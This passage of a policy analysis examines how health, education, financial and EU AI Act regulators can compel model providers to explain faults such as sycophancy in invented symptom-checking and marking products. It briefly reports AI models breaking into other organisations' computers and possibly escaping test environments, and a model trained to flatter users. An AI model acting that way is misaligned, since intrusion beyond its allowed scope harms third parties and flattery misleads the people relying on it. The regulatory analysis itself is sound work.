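A person familiar with the matter told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that each FTC demand ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. It planned to send demands to other AI organisations later and to make senior executives testify. The incidents behind the investigation include unreleased models hacking websites, so the documents may contain little about medical advice or marking. But the demands show that a consumer protection agency can compel model providers to hand over documents without going through the companies that build products on their models.

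### Powers built for privacy and product safety

The ICO can use an information notice to demand information from any person when it investigates certain suspected breaches of data protection law. In 2018 it sent one to Doorstep Dispensaree, a London pharmacy. The pharmacy objected because the medicines regulator, the MHRA, was criminally investigating it. A tribunal upheld the notice in January 2019, although the law allowed the pharmacy to withhold answers that would incriminate it in certain offences.

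Despite this reach, the ICO tends to start with the company whose product people use. When it investigated My AI, Snap's chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, it focused on whether Snap had properly assessed the risks to users' privacy. It issued a preliminary enforcement notice in October 2023 and closed the case in May 2024, after Snap revised its assessment.

The purpose of the power is a greater obstacle than its reach. A model that accepts a patient's theory about indigestion does not necessarily misuse personal data. The case for using the power is stronger for the marking assistant. In 2017, in a case brought by a trainee accountant named Peter Nowak, the EU's highest court held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments are personal data. A pupil's inflated mark might therefore breach the requirement in data protection law that personal data be accurate. The ICO could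 try to question the model provider about the update on this basis. It would then need a lawful basis for passing the provider's answers to an education regulator.

EU market surveillance powers are better suited to product faults. An authority can demand information about a product's supply chain and about other products with the same technical characteristics. It can also buy samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. These powers supplement the EU's more specific rules for medical devices. They would cover the marking assistant only through the AI Act, whose list of high-risk systems includes those for evaluating learning outcomes, and only once the Act's duties for such systems apply.

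It is less clear whether an authority could use these powers to question the company behind the model. The AI Act extends them to the operators it regulates, which include model providers, so a national authority could argue that it may question a provider directly. But under the Act, the AI Office handles enforcement against providers, and authorities that cannot get information about a model are supposed to ask that office. A provider would therefore have good grounds to contest a national authority's demand.

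The UK has a simpler rule for medical devices. Under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021, the health secretary can serve an information notice on a person who holds information needed to decide on measures such as suspending a device. That person does not have to be the device's manufacturer. The MHRA acts for the health secretary, so if patients reported that the symptom checker had dismissed chest pain, it could plausibly use this power to ask the model provider what had changed.

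### Component makers in US device law

The FDA's quality rules apply to device manufacturers but exempt companies that make only components. The rules define a component as any material, part or software intended to be included in a finished device. The FDA encourages component makers to follow the rules voluntarily. The device manufacturer must choose its suppliers carefully, check what they deliver and, where appropriate, get their written agreement to give notice of changes before making them.

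The FDA chose this boundary itself. The statute's definition of a device includes its components, and in 1993 the agency proposed extending the quality rules to component makers. Many companies objected, and the agency dropped the proposal from its 1996 final rule. One concern was that suppliers of ordinary parts, who do little business with device makers, would stop selling to them rather than accept inspections.

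Model providers could respond in the same way. Medical devices probably account for a small share of their sales. A provider that faced FDA inspections because a symptom checker used its model could prohibit medical use in its terms, but patients would still ask its general chatbot about chest pain. The exemption therefore has a purpose, but it fits a language model less well than a screw, which a device manufacturer can measure and which does not change after installation.

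It is also uncertain whether a rented model is a component, because the manufacturer never receives a copy to put in the device. If the model counts as a service, the manufacturer still has to control its supplier, and the provider still has no quality duties of its own. The FDA also has no general subpoena power in its ordinary oversight of devices. After the update, it could inspect the symptom checker's manufacturer, read its contract and complaint files, and ask why the manufacturer had not noticed the change. But it could get the provider's test results only through the manufacturer, or if the provider chose to share them.

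### What education regulators can compel

Ofsted's inspectors have a right to enter a school in England and to inspect and copy its records and any other documents about it that they need. They can also check the operation of computers that hold those records. Anyone who intentionally obstructs them can be fined up to £2,500. An inspector could therefore look at the marking assistant on a school's own computers, read the contract and compare the assistant's marks with teachers' marks. The law gives Ofsted no power to order the software company, or the model provider that supplies it, to answer questions or send test results. Ofsted has also told inspectors that they do not have to evaluate AI tools in their own right.

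Ofqual has a stronger power over a smaller group. Organisations that award recognised qualifications must give it the information it asks for, and it can fine them up to 10% of their turnover for breaking its conditions. One condition makes an awarding organisation responsible for work it hands to other companies. If an examination board used the marking assistant, Ofqual could demand evidence that the marks were reliable, and the board would have to get that evidence from the software company. Ofqual could not make the same demand about marks for ordinary classwork.

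The US Department of Education mainly has power over schools, universities and other bodies that receive federal money. Its civil rights office can demand records from a school district that uses a discriminatory tool. Under the main federal law on pupils' records, the department can bar a school from giving a company access to those records for at least five years if the company has misused them. The threat of a ban might persuade a software company to cooperate on privacy, but it would be of little use in investigating a marking fault. Federal law generally forbids the department to control the curriculum or the choice of teaching materials. The department's inspector general can subpoena documents from private companies, but only for audits and investigations of the department's programmes, which would rarely include a school's choice of marking software.

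In an ordinary case, none of these bodies could make the model provider explain its update. An inspector who had already found the fault could ask the school to raise it with the software company, whose contract with the provider might entitle it to an answer.

### Providers in another country

The leading model providers outside China are American companies, so most regulators that want information from them must request it from a company abroad. Whether regulators can compel such a company to answer depends on the wording of the statute. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Serious Fraud Office could not compel KBR, an American engineering company with no office in the UK, to produce documents it held abroad. The Court of Appeal later read competition law more broadly, holding that the Competition and Markets Authority could demand information from the German parent companies of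 BMW and Volkswagen.

A company can ignore a valid demand for information. In October 2025 Ofcom, which enforces the UK's online safety law, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to respond to its requests. 4chan, which had no significant business in the UK to lose, had already sued Ofcom in a US federal court to stop it from enforcing the law in the United States. A large model provider has offices, staff and paying customers in the UK, so it is more likely to answer a demand or challenge it in a British court.

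The device regulator can also keep the symptom checker off the market. This puts pressure on a foreign provider only to the extent that the provider values the manufacturer's business, and it may value that business very little.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the banks

Financial supervisors have more legal power and political influence than almost any other sector regulator. In April 2026, they urgently wanted to know how easily a model like Anthropic's newly announced Claude Mythos Preview could break into banks' ageing computer systems, and whether the banks were ready. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to roughly 50 organisations so that they could repair their software first.

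**United States.** On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury, Fox News reported, citing Bloomberg. Those present included the chief executives of Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. The officials warned the banks about Anthropic's Mythos model. The administration also urged them to use it to find their own weaknesses, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026).

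Officials themselves had more trouble getting access to Mythos. A week later the Treasury was seeking access to look for vulnerabilities, Semafor reported, and it was still negotiating on 21 April. By then Anthropic had briefed CISA, the agency that helps protect banks and power plants from cyberattacks, but had not given it the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The National Security Agency was using Mythos, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly evaluating it.

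The Federal Reserve waited longer for access to Mythos. CNBC's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (July 2026) reported that the Fed had gone at least three months without it. Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor, told a Senate committee on 15 July that he was still asking. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. JPMorgan Chase, which the Fed supervises, had been a Glasswing partner from the start.

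**United Kingdom.** The Bank of England put Mythos on the agenda of a group where it discusses operational risks with the industry. Members include the chief executives of the eight largest banks, the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre. British officials also had independent technical evidence from the AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos and found it broadly comparable to rival models on single tasks but better at combining steps into a complete intrusion. Mythos was the first model to carry out one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

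The group met on 22 April and said the industry was "prepared" for the risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Because the group includes the banks, its statement is weak evidence that their systems could withstand an attack.

**Euro area.** In mid-April, the European Central Bank (ECB) was gathering information about Mythos and planned to ask banks about their preparations in its regular dialogue with their staff. It had not scheduled a special meeting with their top management, a source told Reuters (*ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model*, Insurance Journal, 2026). But the banks had not used the model, so they could not tell the ECB much about it. The Financial Times reported that some European regulators said they had not been kept informed, and that most had been unable to test the model (*Latest AI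 models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, The Irish Times). ECB President Christine Lagarde said she did not think a governance framework for such models existed.

On 21 April Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have access to Mythos. *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain) reported the same day, citing sources, that access for European banks could take days or weeks. Anthropic added more than 150 organisations in 15 countries to Glasswing in June.

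These accounts describe meetings, briefings and negotiations, but no legal order to Anthropic from a financial supervisor. Supervisors relied on their authority over the banks and on the company's willingness to cooperate. Some of their powers might have reached further. The Bank of England can demand information relevant to financial stability from companies that provide services to the firms it supervises, and the ECB can question companies to which banks have outsourced work. US supervisors can examine some companies that perform services for banks. But these powers depend on a company's work for banks, and the main danger from Mythos was that attackers might one day use something like it. To use these powers, a supervisor would have had to show that Anthropic already supplied a bank with a relevant service and that the power covered questions about Mythos.

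Another part of the US government made the clearest use of legal force. In June, an export control directive made Anthropic disable access to Mythos 5, a later version, and to a related model, Fable 5. The government lifted the controls by the end of the month. Its export control power let it decide who could use the models but gave the Federal Reserve no information about them.

Supervisors could have learned more from the banks that were testing Mythos. A bank generally has to answer its supervisor's questions, so the Fed could have asked JPMorgan what the model had found in its systems. The answers would have helped protect other banks, but neither they nor access to the model would have provided Anthropic's own records of how it had tested the model and where the safeguards had failed.

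### Whether a school inspectorate could have secured the same attention

Suppose Ofsted had written to the model provider in the week after the update to ask why pupils were getting credit for confident mistakes. It could not have summoned the heads of the country's largest software companies, and it had no security agency testing the model for classroom faults. The provider had urgent reasons to talk to banks, because they were potential customers and an attack on one could have spread alarm through the financial system, but a few overly generous marks created no similar emergency. Ofsted would probably have received a polite reply and perhaps a link to the model's published documentation.

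Officials with power over companies in general may act when the harm to children is serious. Concern for children prompted the FTC's orders about AI companions, and in October 2026 a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. A school inspectorate that found strong evidence of harm might do best to take it to one of these officials, but they would have to decide whether to spend time on a marking fault or on problems such as hacking and self-harm.

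Attention also has limited value unless a regulator can compel answers. The banks' supervisors had the attention of finance ministers, and *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) was still warning about the risks of frontier AI in August. Yet the Federal Reserve spent at least three months asking for a model that a bank it supervises already had. An inspectorate needs much less than the model itself. A short description of the fault and the date of the update would let it warn schools and ask them to check recent marks. A provider could supply both without revealing a trade secret, but at present Ofsted depends on it to do so voluntarily.

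## Getting information through the authority that regulates the model

In the EU, a regulator that cannot question a model provider can ask the authority that supervises model providers to do so. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission supervises model providers through its AI Office, while national market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules for finished products. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, Marcelin (2026) calls this a hybrid enforcement model. A few provisions let a national authority get information about a model through the AI Office.

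The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amending law, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, changes who supervises some products. It also postpones until December 2027 or August 2028 the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are products whose use the Act lists as high-risk. The steps below therefore describe what an EU country's device and education authorities could do after those dates if the two invented products were sold there.

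### The file a model provider must keep

Article 53(1)(a) of the Act requires a model provider to write technical documentation for its model, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. The documentation must cover the model's training, testing and evaluation results. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and size, the tasks it suits, the training method, the main design choices and the origin of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk because their failures could cause harm on a large scale, must also describe how they evaluated the model, looked for its limits and tested it adversarially.

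The file must also state what the provider designed the model to optimise for, which could help explain the invented fault. A regulator that read that the model was rewarded for answers users like, as happened in OpenAI's GPT-4o episode, would know to test for flattery. But Annex XI does not require providers to list failure modes and what triggers them, so the file might not mention chest pain or marking.

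Many providers have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. Signatories promise to update the file when they update the model and to keep old versions of the file for ten years, so an investigator could compare the descriptions from before and after an update. Under the code, national authorities are also expected to send their requests through the AI Office, although the Act lists those authorities as recipients of the file.

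Some models have no such file, because providers of free and open-source models are exempt from keeping one unless the model poses systemic risk. In *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, Veale and Quintais (2026) say the rules may create loopholes around open-source models and fine-tuning, and find significant omissions in the code.

### The Commission's powers to ask and to test

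The Commission can demand the file under Article 91 of the Act, and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. A provider that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Next Web reported that providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. An American company is therefore easier to reach under this law than under many of the statutes sector regulators use.

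If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*, after consulting a board of member state representatives. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets the Commission request access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, as well as every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, and can appoint outside experts after checking their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Evaluators with this access could run the same chest-pain conversations on the versions of the model from before and after the update.

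The main obstacle is that the Commission has these powers to check whether the model provider has met its own duties. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks. A model that agrees too readily with a patient does not clearly breach any of the provider's duties. The code of practice names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Flattery only loosely resembles harmful manipulation. The Commission would have a stronger case if the provider had changed the model without updating the file.

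The same problem limits the Commission's emergency power. The Commission can keep a model off the market when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, but only after a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act.

A national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers. activeMind.legal's *Article 88* reproduces the condition that the request must be necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its own tasks under the Act. That condition could allow a request for information about a product fault even if nobody suspects the provider of an infringement, though a provider might dispute that. The Act does not oblige the Commission to agree or set a deadline for its reply, and the implementing regulation contains no procedure for these requests.

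### When a national investigation stalls

*Article 75* contains a stronger right. Its third paragraph covers investigations of high-risk AI systems that an authority cannot finish because it lacks information about the underlying model. For the symptom-checking assistant, the procedure would work as follows:

1. The authority that supervises medical devices opens an investigation under the AI Act. *Article 74* gives it this role unless the member state chooses another body.
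2. It demands the integrator's records. The Act entitles it to the product's full documentation and to the data used to train and test the product. If those are not enough, it can also ask for the source code. The integrator shows that its own software did not change but cannot explain what happened to the model.
3. The authority makes "all appropriate efforts" to get the missing information.
4. It sends the AI Office a reasoned request that identifies the missing information and explains why the investigation cannot end without it.
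5. The AI Office enforces access to the information and replies without delay, within 30 days at most.

The Act does not define "appropriate efforts", so a careful authority would keep the integrator's letter to the model provider, the provider's answer, and its own letter to the provider. It might also need to show that it had tested the product, since the AI Office could otherwise object that the authority could have answered its question with a test.

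The AI Office decides how much the authority receives, since it must supply the information that it "considers to be relevant" to whether the high-risk system complies with the Act. The authority asked because it did not know what the provider's records contained, so it would struggle to notice if something useful were missing. Article 75 provides no way to challenge the AI Office's selection.

Lawmakers took this wording almost unchanged from a procedure in EU product law that national authorities use to get information from one another across borders. Article 75 also applies the rest of that procedure, with the necessary changes. An authority can refuse a request under the procedure if the applicant has not shown a sufficient need or if answering would seriously disrupt the authority's own work. The AI Office could argue that it can refuse on the same grounds.

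A precise request leaves less room to choose which information to share. The device authority could ask for the date of the update, a description of the training changes, and the results of any tests of how often the model accepted users' mistaken statements before and after the update.

The marking assistant would follow the same procedure, because marking is on the Act's high-risk list. The tutoring function might not count as high-risk if the tutor only explains exercises and its assessments do not steer what pupils learn next. It is also less clear who would make the request. The Act makes financial supervisors responsible for AI that financial institutions use in their services, and it gives device authorities a similar role, but it lets member states choose the authority for schools. If a country chose a telecoms regulator, the school inspectorate would have to persuade it to investigate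 before anybody could approach the AI Office.

### What an authority may do with the answer

*Article 78*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. Authorities must also keep the information secure and delete it once they no longer need it (Springlex, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). These rules probably make providers more willing to hand over test results, and they still allow authorities to issue warnings. For example, the device authority could tell clinics that the assistant had begun to accept harmless explanations for chest pain, but it could not publish the provider's records and would need a good legal reason to show them to the integrator.

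The device authority could share what it learned in confidence with the authority responsible for AI in schools. An inspectorate with no role under the Act would have a weaker claim to see it.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights have a separate right to information under Article 77. For example, an equality body might want to know whether the marking assistant's lenient marking of confident mistakes had favoured boys over girls. It can ask the market surveillance authority for any information or documentation that exists under the Act and that it needs for its work. The authority must grant access without undue delay, if necessary by requesting the material from the company. If the documents do not answer the question, the equality body can ask the authority to arrange tests of the product.

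Before the 2026 amendment, bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights could demand the documents directly. Now they depend on the market surveillance authority, which may depend on the AI Office for information about the model. While the amendment was a proposal, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission called for changes that would help such bodies "promptly and effectively obtain, understand and use" the documents (IHREC's *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*). Few school inspectorates can use Article 77, because few enforce EU law on fundamental rights.

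### When the model provider also makes the product

Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises a product when one company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the product. If a model provider sells its own marking assistant to schools, the national authority therefore loses its power to investigate the provider, though it can still question a school that uses the product.

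The national authority can ask the AI Office to look into the matter. Its request must name the company, describe the facts, identify the rules that the company has allegedly broken and give well-founded reasons for the suspicion. The AI Office must take the "utmost account" of the request, but has up to four months to say whether it will act. If it acts, it must report major developments and the outcome, without confidential details.

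The AI Office has stronger powers over the product than most education authorities have. It can enter the company's premises in the EU, question its staff and impose daily penalties until the company answers. But it may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so an education authority that wanted to correct pupils' results under its own law could not count on receiving the evidence.

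Medical devices are an exception to the AI Office's exclusive role. If the provider made the symptom checker, the device authority would still supervise it. The authority could also demand the records directly, because the product's maker would hold them.

| Product | Another company makes the model | The model provider makes the product |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom-checking assistant | The device authority investigates the integrator and can ask the AI Office for information about the model, with an answer due within 30 days | The device authority investigates the provider and can demand its records directly |
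| Marking assistant | The national authority investigates the integrator and can ask the AI Office for information about the model, with an answer due within 30 days | The AI Office investigates; the national authority can ask it to act and may wait four months for a decision |

The amendment also leaves room to reduce the duties on medical devices. Devices remain in the part of Annex I whose products must meet both the AI Act's requirements and their own sector's law, but machinery has moved to a part where almost none of the Act applies directly. By August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements can be limited for products whose sector law protects people at least as well. According to the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the aim is to reduce paperwork and duplication without reducing protection. Because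 the AI Office has to supply only information relevant to compliance with the Act, fewer requirements for devices would also mean fewer reasons to request information about a model.

### The wait until 2027 and 2028

The rules for high-risk systems in education, employment and other listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2028. According to the recitals, the rules were postponed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The postponement covers both the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duties that follow from that classification.

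Article 75 is already in force, but a request for model information has to help establish whether a high-risk system breaks the Act. Neither invented product has high-risk duties until the later dates, so a device authority that wrote to the AI Office about chest pain in December 2026 would probably have no right to an answer. Article 88 would help little, because it covers only an authority's tasks under the Act. For now, those tasks mainly concern banned practices and transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

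The Act will cover a high-risk system that was on sale before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether an unannounced update to another company's model counts as such a change to a symptom checker that uses it. If it does not, the integrator could keep selling a product that behaves differently every few months without ever coming under the new duties. Products intended for public authorities, which may include a marking assistant for state schools, must comply by August 2030 in any case.

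An integrator can complain to the Commission that the model provider has broken its duties, including its duty to give integrators documentation. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July. A device authority could use its existing powers to press the maker of the symptom checker for an explanation, and suggest that the maker complain if the provider would not help. The maker might hesitate to accuse a supplier it needs, and a complaint would not entitle the device authority to see what the Commission found.

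### The first information requests

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office titled each one "Simple request for information" and asked additional questions of providers whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, found the requests more complicated than the word "simple" suggests.

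The European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission did not name them. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that they included only some developers of the most advanced models because the Commission was already in close contact with others (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

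The safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Neither Euractiv nor The Star reported the deadlines. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv.

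The AI Office then asked about accidents. By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after AI systems broke into other organisations' computers, the German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The incidents happened during testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment.

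These requests show that the AI Office can question many providers within weeks of gaining the power to do so. The answers to its question about monitoring after release might include useful information about sycophancy. But the reported subjects are theft, hacking and copyright, and none of the reports mentions a request from a health or education authority. The office also prefers to begin with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with providers a "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where these dialogues fail. A device authority would not necessarily learn what a provider had said in one.

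### The United States and the United Kingdom

American and British sector regulators have no equivalent of Article 75. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers, concentrating on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The FDA could ask CAISI to run a set of chest-pain conversations or to pass on a question, which the provider could choose to answer. But CAISI cannot order the provider to explain an update, and its agreement with the provider might prevent it from telling the FDA what it already knows.

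The UK's AI Security Institute is in a similar position. The MHRA may be able to question a model provider itself, so it would need the institute mainly for technical advice. Ofsted would need the institute to assign staff to investigate a marking fault, and Ofsted and the institute would then both depend on the provider's goodwill.

A voluntary body has the advantage of being able to start work as soon as a regulator asks, without the regulator having to show that it has made appropriate efforts to get the information itself or that it suspects an infringement. It also tests models before release, when faults are easier for the provider to fix. The EU could combine this flexibility with its legal powers if the AI Office chose to answer informal questions from national authorities, within the limits of confidentiality.

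### The case for and against an intermediary

A single expert authority avoids much duplicated work. Without one, device, education and financial authorities in 27 countries might all write to the same provider about the same update, and few of them employ anyone who could interpret the answer. The AI Office can hire specialists, learn how each provider keeps its records and compare providers' answers. A provider may also speak more openly to one authority with strict confidentiality rules than to dozens. Christoph argues that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed EU data protection cases, where 27 national authorities differ in resources and approach.

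An intermediary could also see a connection that sector regulators would miss. If the device authority asked about patients with chest pain and an education authority asked about generous marks, the AI Office would have two requests about the same model on the same weekend, and could tell both authorities that the fault was probably the same. This is a strong argument for the EU's arrangement, although Article 75 does not require the AI Office to compare requests or to alert an authority that has not asked.

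Delay is the most serious drawback for the symptom checker. Suppose the device authority needs six weeks to receive enough reports, gives the integrator two weeks to respond and the model provider three, and spends a week writing its request. If the AI Office takes the full 30 days, its reply arrives about 16 weeks after the update. At the earlier example's rate of 200 dangerous answers a year, the symptom checker would give about 60 in that time. The provider might also have withdrawn the earlier version by then, making comparison much harder. The device authority could not responsibly wait for the reply before ordering the maker to add a fixed emergency message.

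The AI Office also has limited staff and other urgent work. Fortune (2026) reported that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph reports. When officials are dealing with models that hack other companies, they are unlikely to put a few overly generous marks first. The 30-day limit gives a national authority some protection against this, since it applies however busy the office is. The four-month limit for products made by model providers gives much less protection.

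The authority that regulates a model can pass on only the information it receives, which it may not be able to check. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, points out that the most demanding duties in the Act rest on providers' own declarations and calls for more capacity to verify those declarations. The Commission also spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed to share it in June 2026, The Next Web reported. That was before the Commission could compel access, so the same request should now be easier to enforce.

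The AI Office is most useful for facts that only the provider has, such as the date of an update, a change in training or the results of an internal test. Asking it is a poor substitute for testing the product, which a device authority can do within days. Much of the delay and filtering would disappear if the AI Office and national authorities agreed in advance on a short list of facts that are always relevant, starting with update dates and known failure modes. They have until December 2027, when the first requests about high-risk systems can arrive.

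## Information that suppliers must pass down the chain, in AI and in chemicals

A supply-chain disclosure duty requires a supplier to give its customer specified information about what it sells. The regulator can then use its existing powers over the customer to read that information in the customer's files, without approaching the supplier. A device authority could learn about a foundation model this way from the maker of the symptom checker, if the law requires the model provider to give the maker useful information.

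The EU's AI Act requires model providers to pass information down the supply chain, but it requires little information about how a model fails. EU chemicals law has required suppliers to pass safety information to their customers for much longer, and inspectors have checked how well suppliers comply.

### What a model provider owes an integrator

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires a model provider to write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own products. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, enable them to comply with the Act, and contain at least the items in Annex XII. The provider may still protect its trade secrets, and the exemption for free and open-source models without systemic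 risk applies here too.

A "good understanding" of a model's limitations should include knowing that it has begun to agree with patients who dismiss their chest pain. But the European Commission's *Annex XII* is mostly a list of specifications. It covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its data. It has no item for test results, known faults or differences between versions, so a provider could complete every item and tell the integrator almost nothing about the model's behaviour. The integrator could argue that this falls short of a good understanding, but would have to do so without knowing what the provider had left out.

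The symptom checker's maker has its most pressing duties under medical device law, but Article 53 mentions only integrators' obligations under the AI Act. Recital 101 of the Act, an explanatory passage that is not binding by itself, refers more broadly to obligations "under this or other regulations". The maker would have to rely on that wording if the provider objected that device law did not concern it.

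### The Model Documentation Form

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which many providers have signed, turns these duties into a form in its transparency chapter. The form marks whether each item is for integrators, national authorities or the AI Office. Providers should give integrators their items without waiting for a request, but authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office asks.

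| Item | Integrators | National authorities | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the model and its public versions, and release date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software and hardware needed to use the model | Yes | No | No |
| Number of parameters | Range | Range | Figure |
| Type and general source of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subjects, regions and languages the data cover | No | Yes | Yes |
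| Measures against bias in the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the provider designed the model to optimise for, and why | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computing power used in training | No | Order of magnitude | Figure |

The maker of the marking assistant would want to know which languages the training data cover, since some pupils are still learning the language of instruction. It would also want to know whether the provider had rewarded the model for pleasing its users. Under the form, only authorities receive these two facts. Even authorities may not get much detail, because the recommended length for the whole description of the training process is 400 words. None of the three columns includes test results or known failure modes, although providers of the most capable models must document their evaluations separately.

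Signatories also promise to provide further information that an integrator needs to understand the model's limitations and comply with the Act. They must reply within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances, and again don't have to disclose trade secrets. The maker of the symptom checker could ask whether the provider had changed how the model responds to mistaken statements. At the earlier example's rate, the symptom checker would give about eight more dangerous answers in those 14 days, far fewer than in the 16 weeks that a request through the AI Office might take.

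But the maker can ask about the fault only after noticing it. Signatories must revise their documentation when they update a model, but the chapter does not require them to alert customers who have the old version. Even a revised document might not help with the invented update, because the changes to the training would appear in the part of the form that integrators do not receive. Their own copy might differ only in the list of versions.

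An integrator's access to answers also depends on which provider it uses. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's page about the code, lists 21 signatories and notes that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so xAI must show in another way that it meets its transparency obligations. A maker that builds on an xAI model has the same rights under Article 53 as any other maker, but no promise of an answer within 14 days.

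### Written agreements for high-risk products

Integrators will have another source of information once the rules for high-risk systems apply. Article 25(4) requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the maker will receive. Together, these must be enough for the maker to comply fully with the Act. The July 2026 amendment explicitly added AI models to the list of supplies that need such an agreement.

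Suppliers of open-source foundation models need an agreement, although suppliers of free and open-source tools do not. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download may therefore be exempt from the documentation duty but still need a contract with a maker it does not know. The Act does not explain how the two would find each other.

The amendment also introduced a duty to disclose "known limitations and failure modes", but in a neighbouring paragraph that applies only when someone changes a finished AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, as the European Commission's *Article 25* sets out. For example, if a software company sold another firm's general writing assistant to schools for marking, the assistant's original maker would have to share technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give the company access for testing. The maker could avoid these duties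 by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system.

The makers of the two invented products rent a model, not a finished assistant, so they would rely on their written agreements with the model's supplier. Article 25(4) lets the parties decide what their agreement contains, so a small company would have to ask one of the world's largest technology companies to add a sentence about failure modes. The small company would at least have a legal basis for asking, because it could say that it cannot assess its product's risks without knowing how the model fails.

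A regulator would see the results in the maker's file, which it can demand during an investigation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* also requires the file to list the versions of relevant software and any requirements for version updates. If the symptom checker uses the provider's undated model name, an honest maker would write that the model can change at any time. A regulator that read this before anything went wrong could ask the maker how it would notice a change.

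### Longer chains and suppliers that opt out

Many makers of high-risk products rent their model through a cloud host and have no contract with the provider that developed it. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) compares two ways for information to reach them. In a direct arrangement, the maker would have a separate agreement with each supplier, including the model provider. In a chain-based arrangement, the maker would ask the cloud host, and the host would ask the model provider.

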